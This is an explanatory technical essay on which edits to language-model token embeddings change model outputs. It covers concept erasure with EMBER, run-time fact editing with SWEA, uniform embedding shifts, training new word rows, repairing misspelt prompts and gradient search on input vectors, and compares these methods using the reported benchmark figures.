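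In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether the space around each token is smooth and fairly flat, and many tokens in several open models failed. They expect prompts containing these tokens to produce less stable responses than equivalent prompts without them. This suggests that moving different tokens' vectors by the same distance could have quite different effects.

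One hobbyist experiment tried to separate the meanings of ambiguous words such as "bank" by training Pythia-1.4B to push the meanings' hidden states apart in a middle layer. Perplexity rose only from 21.1 to 22.6. The model sometimes followed the context better when other words pointed to the wrong meaning, but it did worse on sentences that used both meanings. Unlike a post-hoc edit, training let the weights adjust to the new geometry. Editing the embedding matrix could not have separated the meanings this way, because both meanings of "bank" share one row.

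## Which embedding edits do change what a model says?

Moving word vectors closer together or further apart gives unreliable results, but several research groups have changed models' answers by choosing the direction of an edit in other ways. Some of their edits rewrite the embedding matrix, which should do little according to the informal argument. Others are run-time edits, which leave the matrix alone and alter the vectors as a prompt enters the first layer.

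### Removing a concept from the embedding matrix

The strongest counter-evidence is EMBER, the method Suslik and colleagues use to erase concepts by permanently editing the embedding matrix. For each concept, it changes 31 to 86 rows in Gemma-2-2B, or 22 to 174 in Llama-3.1-8B, and leaves every other weight unchanged.

To find the directions to remove, the researchers took 300 sentences from Wikipedia pages about the concept and 300 from the rest of Wikipedia. They put the embeddings of all the tokens in these sentences into a matrix A, one column per token, and approximated it as a product:

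A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a direction in the embedding space, and the entry Yᵢₜ is the amount of direction i in the embedding of token t. They used 100 directions for Gemma and 200 for Llama. An ordinary factorisation would spread each direction over nearly all the tokens, so they kept only the largest 1% of each direction's coefficients and set the rest to zero, which limits each direction to a small group of tokens. They then solved for Z and Y in turn until the approximation stopped improving.

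Most of these directions have nothing to do with the concept. To filter them, the researchers computed

ρᵢ = (average |Yᵢₜ| over tokens found only in the concept sentences) / (average |Yᵢₜ| over tokens found only in the other sentences)

and kept the directions with ρ above 2. A language model then described what each direction's tokens had in common, from a prompt that didn't name the concept, and a second prompt asked whether the description matched it. On average, only 1.7 directions per concept passed these filters in Gemma and 2.6 in Llama. The one for Harry Potter in Gemma linked names such as Hogwarts, Dumbledore and Hermione.

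The edit subtracts these directions from the embeddings that contain them:

eₜ ← eₜ − δ · Σ Yᵢₜ zᵢ

The sum runs over the concept's directions, zᵢ is column i of Z, and δ is the strength of the edit. A strength of 1 removes exactly the part the factorisation attributes to the concept. Higher strengths go further and push the embedding in the opposite direction. The researchers tried eight strengths from 0.5 to 200 and chose the best one for each concept by testing the edited model on a separate set of questions.

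Precise edits of this kind can be large. In both models, erasure kept improving up to a strength of about 50. Suppose the concept's part of an embedding is a tenth as long as the whole and at right angles to the rest. At a strength of 50, the edit is then five times as long as the embedding and turns it by about 84 degrees, further than the noise in causal tracing does.

### Targeted edits, averages and noise

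Suslik and colleagues tested 18 concepts, including baseball, heroin and the Second World War, with four-option questions, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. They compared EMBER with two arbitrary edits to the same rows: averaging over the whole vocabulary and random noise.

| | Llama: accuracy | Llama: above-chance accuracy removed | Gemma: accuracy | Gemma: above-chance accuracy removed |
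|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 84.4% | – | 73.3% | – |
| EMBER | 45.8% | 65% | 49.4% | 49% |
| Averaging | 69.6% | 25% | 62.8% | 22% |
| Noise | 76.9% | 13% | 62.2% | 23% |

The second and fourth columns of figures show how much of the unedited model's advantage over guessing disappeared. For Llama with EMBER, this is (84.4 − 45.8) / (84.4 − 25), or 65%. EMBER removed about five times as much of this advantage as noise did in Llama, and about twice as much in Gemma.

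The researchers scaled the noise for each token to the length of EMBER's edit and tried the same range of strengths for both methods. They then chose a strength for each method separately, so the table compares the methods at their best compromise between erasure and side effects rather than at equal edit length. EMBER's side effects were somewhat larger. In Llama, accuracy on neighbouring topics, such as other fantasy novels, fell from 92.4% to 85.4% with EMBER and to 90.6% with noise. EMBER lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, by only 1.4 points.

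The arbitrary edits were much more effective when the models had to write an answer instead of choosing one. Llama's accuracy on these questions fell from 67.1% to 35.8% with EMBER, to 40.9% with averaging and to 47.4% with noise. In Gemma, the results of the three methods were within six points of each other. Even arbitrary changes to a few dozen rows can have a large effect, and the advantage of a targeted edit depends partly on the test. Perhaps a damaged name is enough to stop a model from producing an answer, while a list of options gives it other clues.

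Another comparison, which used a sparse autoencoder in place of EMBER's factorisation, shows how much the choice of direction matters. A sparse autoencoder is a small network commonly used to break a model's vectors into interpretable parts, and this one was trained on the same embedding matrix. In Gemma, edits based on the autoencoder changed about as many tokens as EMBER did (54 against 60) but scored 0.41 on a combined measure of erasure and side effects, compared with 0.72 for EMBER. In Llama, the autoencoder found three or four directions each for Harry Potter and baseball, but removing them left accuracy unchanged at every strength. Removing directions that look relevant to a concept may therefore have no measurable effect on the model's answers about it.

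Applying a factorisation similar to EMBER's to Llama's MLP layers reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions to 43.8%, about the same as with EMBER, but it reduced accuracy on neighbouring topics more than EMBER did, to 75.1%. The MLP edit was far more effective on written answers, leaving only 10.7% correct. EMBER left more than a third correct, so much of the knowledge was still accessible.

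### Was the knowledge in the embeddings?

Suslik and colleagues take their results as evidence that embeddings hold much of a model's knowledge about a concept. But the edit would also work if embeddings mainly identified the concept and later layers stored the facts, because the MLP layers would then receive the wrong key for their lookup. Some of the answers fit this explanation well. After the researchers combined EMBER with the MLP edit to erase Harry Potter from Gemma, the model responded to "Who is Hermione?" by asking for more context, as if the question contained no name.

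In a relearning experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the erased models on paragraphs that discussed the concept but left out the answers to the test questions. If accuracy recovers, the erasure probably only blocked access to the knowledge. The table gives Llama's multiple-choice accuracy on five concepts. RMU is an older method that trains some of the layers to turn text about the concept into random vectors.

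| Method | After erasure | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER alone | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| MLP factorisation alone | 45.0% | 54.2% |
| MLP factorisation and EMBER | 31.9% | 40.8% |
| RMU alone | 23.0% | 67.9% |
| RMU and EMBER | 22.7% | 44.8% |

Relearning restored most of the accuracy that RMU had removed, even though RMU had seemed to erase the concepts completely. Adding EMBER hardly changed the result right after erasure, but it cut the accuracy after relearning by 23 points. The edited rows evidently still mattered after further training of the whole model, which would be surprising if later layers could easily compensate for them.

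However, the model edited with EMBER alone regained about 12 points, so some of the knowledge had survived the edit. Slow relearning is also not unique to embedding edits, since the model edited with MLP factorisation regained only about 9 points. EMBER's durability may come partly from fine-tuning, which can leave embeddings almost fixed while adjusting other weights, as it did in Santillana's repair.

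### Damage to other uses of a word

Changing a token's row affects every sense of the word. To measure this, Suslik and colleagues had a language model write a prompt that used each edited token in an unrelated sense, then compared the answers before and after erasure. After EMBER and the MLP edit erased Valentine's Day from Llama, the model still described the scent of a rose normally, but it defined "romance" as a musical term and got stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic film.

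Incoherent answers were most common for tokens that rarely occur outside the erased concept. The token "Harry" has many other uses, and Gemma could still identify Prince Harry after losing its knowledge of Harry Potter. But ordinary words were sometimes affected too. After one combined edit to erase Halloween, a model asked to explain ghosts explained the word "a" instead. The MLP methods showed the same pattern without editing embeddings, so EMBER can't be the only cause.

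The researchers left the unembedding matrix alone because even small changes to it severely harmed the generated text in early experiments. Gemma-2 has tied embeddings, meaning it uses the same table for input and output, so they had to keep a separate, unedited copy for the output. Someone with access to the weights could copy that table back over the edited one and undo the erasure. The Gemma results also don't show what would happen if an editor changed a tied table directly.

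EMBER edited only the embedding rows for the English tokens in its source text, so a question in another language might still reach the concept through other rows.

### Changing one fact at run time

Replacing one fact with another is harder than erasing a concept, because the edit has to produce a particular new answer. *SWEA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding vectors to the embeddings of the subject's name. It stores the vectors separately and adds them at run time, only when the complete name appears in the prompt, so an edit for "San Francisco" doesn't affect "San Diego". This avoids the problem of shared rows, but the edit misses any alias that isn't on its list of names.

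The vectors come from an optimisation. With every weight in the model frozen, the method searches for an addition e to the name's embeddings that minimises

loss = α · (change in the original predictions) + β · (average of −log P(new answer))

The first term measures how far the model's predictions move from the old ones, and α and β weight the two terms. The average covers several versions of the prompt, each with different text in front, so that the edit doesn't depend on one exact wording.

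A second step weakens the old fact. The researchers estimate how much each component of the name's embedding contributes to the old answer by scaling the embedding up from zero in 20 steps and adding up the gradients. They then subtract a multiple of the most important components:

final edit = e − γ · x_K

Here x_K is the original embedding with every component outside the selected set K replaced by zero, and γ sets how much to subtract.

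Li and colleagues tested 10,000 edits on CounterFact, a collection of false facts for editing experiments. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. This test is lenient, and unedited models already pass it about 15% of the time. PMET, the strongest competing method overall, edits MLP weights.

| | Original prompts | Paraphrases | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
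| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| GPT-J, *SWEA* | 99.6% | 98.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-J, PMET | 99.5% | 92.8% | 71.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, unedited | 14.8% | 15.0% | 82.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, *SWEA* | 98.4% | 93.5% | 79.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, PMET | 97.1% | 87.8% | 69.5% |

These changes enter before the first layer and pass through the whole frozen network, and they almost always make the new answer more likely than the old one. On zsRE, a set of ordinary questions and answers, success on the original questions varied more between models. It was 96.0% for GPT-J but only 50.7% for Llama-2, though PMET scored even lower on Llama-2, at 48.1%.

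The method's weakness was that it often failed to preserve other facts about the subject. On a benchmark that tests the consequences of an edit, GPT-J kept only 41% of these facts for randomly chosen subjects and 29% for popular ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the optimisation brings in unintended knowledge along with the new answer. We would also expect such losses if the edit changes a key that many attributes share, as in the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum example. But ROME, which rewrites MLP weights, kept only 44% and 30%, so the problem may come more from editing facts than from editing embeddings.

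It is also unclear how much the second step contributes, and the optimisation itself probably accounts for most of the effect. In Llama-2, leaving out the second step lowered the average benchmark score by only one or two points. The paper reports a much larger drop for GPT-J, but on the random subjects all six figures for the version without the step are identical to those it gives for MEMIT, another method that edits MLP weights, which looks like a copying error.

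### The same shift for every token

An edit doesn't have to change how the embeddings relate to each other to affect behaviour. Tavares, Semedo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can be Efficiently Steered via Minimal Embedding Layer Transformations*, add one learned vector b to the embedding of every token:

e becomes e + b

TinyTE trains b on examples of a task while the model stays frozen. In Llama-3.1-8B, b has 4,096 numbers, compared with about 8 billion parameters in the model.

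Tavares and colleagues apply the shift at run time, but in this basic form, adding b to every row of the embedding table would have the same effect on the input. In a typical tied model, this edit would also add an equal amount to every token's score, but a uniform change in scores does not affect the softmax probabilities.

The shift raised Llama's score for summarising news articles from 22.5 to 36.2 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a human summary. LoRA, a standard method that trains small additional matrices inside the layers, reached 39.0 with 23 million parameters, so the single vector gave about 83% of LoRA's gain. Retraining the entire embedding matrix reached 37.1 on summaries but did worse than the shift on translation (a BLEU score of 24.8 against 27.3).

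Some of the gain probably comes from teaching the model the expected format. Before training, Gemma-2's Czech–English translations needed about seven edits per reference word to correct, which suggests that the model was writing a lot of extra text. After training, they needed about 0.6. The shift also raised Llama's average on five language-understanding tasks from 77.8 to 83.9, or to 84.1 with one shift for all five. Stopping extra text is unlikely to explain all of that improvement, because Llama already scored well on these tasks without the shift.

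The method still performs much worse on inputs unlike its training examples, and it doesn't help very small models.

Tavares and colleagues also made arbitrary edits to the whole matrix. They picked some of its dimensions at random and replaced each token's value there with the vocabulary average. To measure the effect, they compared the new outputs with the model's own original outputs, so a BLEU score of 100 means identical text:

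| Share of dimensions replaced | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93.3 | 91.5 | 96.2 |
| 5% | 82.4 | 67.2 | 94.3 |
| 20% | 46.4 | 42.1 | 85.6 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 17.2 | 74.6 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.0 | 6.0 |

These figures are for translation. Qwen tolerates a lot of replacement, but in Llama, replacing 5% of the dimensions changed the wording considerably, though the translations weren't necessarily worse. The researchers emphasise how much the models tolerate, but the same kind of arbitrary edit can look weak in one model and destructive in another.

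### Training one new row

Several methods add a row for a new word to the embedding matrix and train only that row. Because the rest of the model stays frozen, prompts without the new word produce exactly the same output as before. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposed this method to give people and models shared words for concepts that lack a name. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) starts the new row from the embedding of an unrelated existing word, then trains it on prompts that use the new word to ask for a particular kind of answer, with the model's default responses as examples of what to avoid.

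Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that a new word steered a model better than LoRA did when both used the same data and settings. LoRA might do better with settings of its own, so this is limited evidence about which method is superior, but it is good evidence that one optimised vector can strongly affect frozen layers. *Concept Tokens* uses the same principle with ordinary next-token training, and cancels the gradient for every embedding row except the new one.

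These rows had no earlier role in the model, so training didn't have to overcome or preserve an existing meaning. Editing the row for a common word would be harder in both respects.

### Repairing misspelt prompts

Spelling errors change a prompt's embeddings without anyone editing the model. A mistyped word usually has no token of its own, so the tokenizer splits it into unusual fragments. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether replacing the fragments' embeddings would help.

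Researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B 100 arithmetic word problems with a mistyped letter in 10% of the words. When a token didn't occur in nearby positions of the correctly spelt prompt, they replaced its embedding with the most similar one from those positions. This edit is made at run time and needs the correct text, so it is useful as an experiment but not as a spellchecker.

On average, the procedure replaced 2.95 of about 75 vectors. Accuracy rose from 0.42 to 0.52, closing 26% of the gap to the 0.80 accuracy on the clean text. A gain of ten problems in a hundred could be partly chance, but it suggests that a few input vectors can determine whether a long calculation succeeds.

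Editing a few vectors may bring only partial recovery because the rest of the prompt still directs attention to the wrong places. In a second experiment, with swapped letters instead of mistyped ones, Zhu and colleagues restored the clean prompt's embeddings and attention patterns separately and together. Restoring only the embeddings brought a statistically clear improvement in just one of four models. Restoring only the attention patterns made three of the models clearly worse. Restoring both recovered between 45% and 71% of the gap in three models, though not in Qwen3.5-9B.

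The effect of an error also depended on where it fell. When the swapped letters were in a number, the models got 77% of previously correct problems wrong, compared with 33% otherwise. In another test, corrupting text relevant to the solution lowered scores by 21.0 points, while corrupting an irrelevant sentence of the same length lowered them by only 2.5. The later layers can often recover a damaged word from its context, but the context doesn't supply a quantity that appears only once. An embedding edit might similarly seem weak on prompts where the surrounding words supply the same information.

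### Why optimised directions work

Most successful edits come from gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each number in the embedding would affect the output, then adjusts all the numbers together to bring the output closer to the target. Because the calculation runs through the whole frozen network, it accounts for how later layers transform the change.

Put all the embeddings in a prompt into one long vector, and let δ be a small change to it. Write M for the combined effect of the layers, so that the final stream changes by Mδ, as in the earlier product of derivatives. If v is the direction in which the final stream must move to raise the desired score, then

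change in score ≈ v · Mδ = (Mᵀv) · δ

The vector g = Mᵀv is the gradient of the score. For a given length of δ, the score rises most when δ points along g. Suppose the embedding has only two components, the layers cancel 90% of any change to the first and triple any change to the second, and v is (1, 1). Then g is (0.1, 3). Adding 1 to the first component raises the score by 0.1, while adding 1 to the second raises it by 3. A search that follows g therefore mostly changes the second component, even if we don't know why the layers suppress the first.

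As in the earlier linear model, a random edit usually has only a small fraction of the effect of an equally long edit along the gradient. The formula becomes inaccurate for larger edits, so an optimiser takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

Pena, in *Gradient Descent on Token Input Embeddings*, tried this on ModernBERT-large, a model that fills in blanks. Pena took the sentence "The animal that says bark is a ____" and adjusted only its input vectors, again at run time, to make the prediction match the one for the same sentence with "neigh". The predictions soon matched, although the vector for "bark" had moved less than 0.8 after 500 steps and "neigh" was about 2.5 away. The new vector was still closest to "bark". It had moved more towards "neigh" than towards any other token, but the cosine similarity between its movement and the direction of "neigh" was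 only about 0.3.

The search even worked from random starting vectors, in both ModernBERT and Llama-3.2-1B. In Llama, 64 random sequences ended up giving almost the same prediction as a real sentence about an animal that neighs, again after the vectors had moved only a short distance. Pena concludes that suitable inputs exist close to almost any starting point.

This experiment is small, and its task is easy for an optimiser. For a ten-token sentence in ModernBERT-large, the optimiser can adjust 10,240 numbers and only has to produce one prediction. Pena also didn't compare the result with random moves of the same length. But the experiment makes it hard to believe that the later layers absorb embedding changes in general. They may absorb most random changes and still respond strongly to a short move in the right direction.

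EMBER is a partial exception to this explanation, because its directions come from the embedding matrix alone. The later layers affect only the strength of the edit, which is chosen based on the edited model's answers. EMBER probably works because training fitted the later layers to the embedding matrix, so a direction that many related tokens share is often one that those layers use. This isn't guaranteed, since the autoencoder's directions failed in Llama.

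Optimisation also ensures only what its loss function measures. *SWEA* penalises changes to the original predictions, but the edited model still loses many other facts about the subject. Pena's search had no penalty for side effects, and nobody has tested how the altered vector for "bark" affects a sentence about trees.
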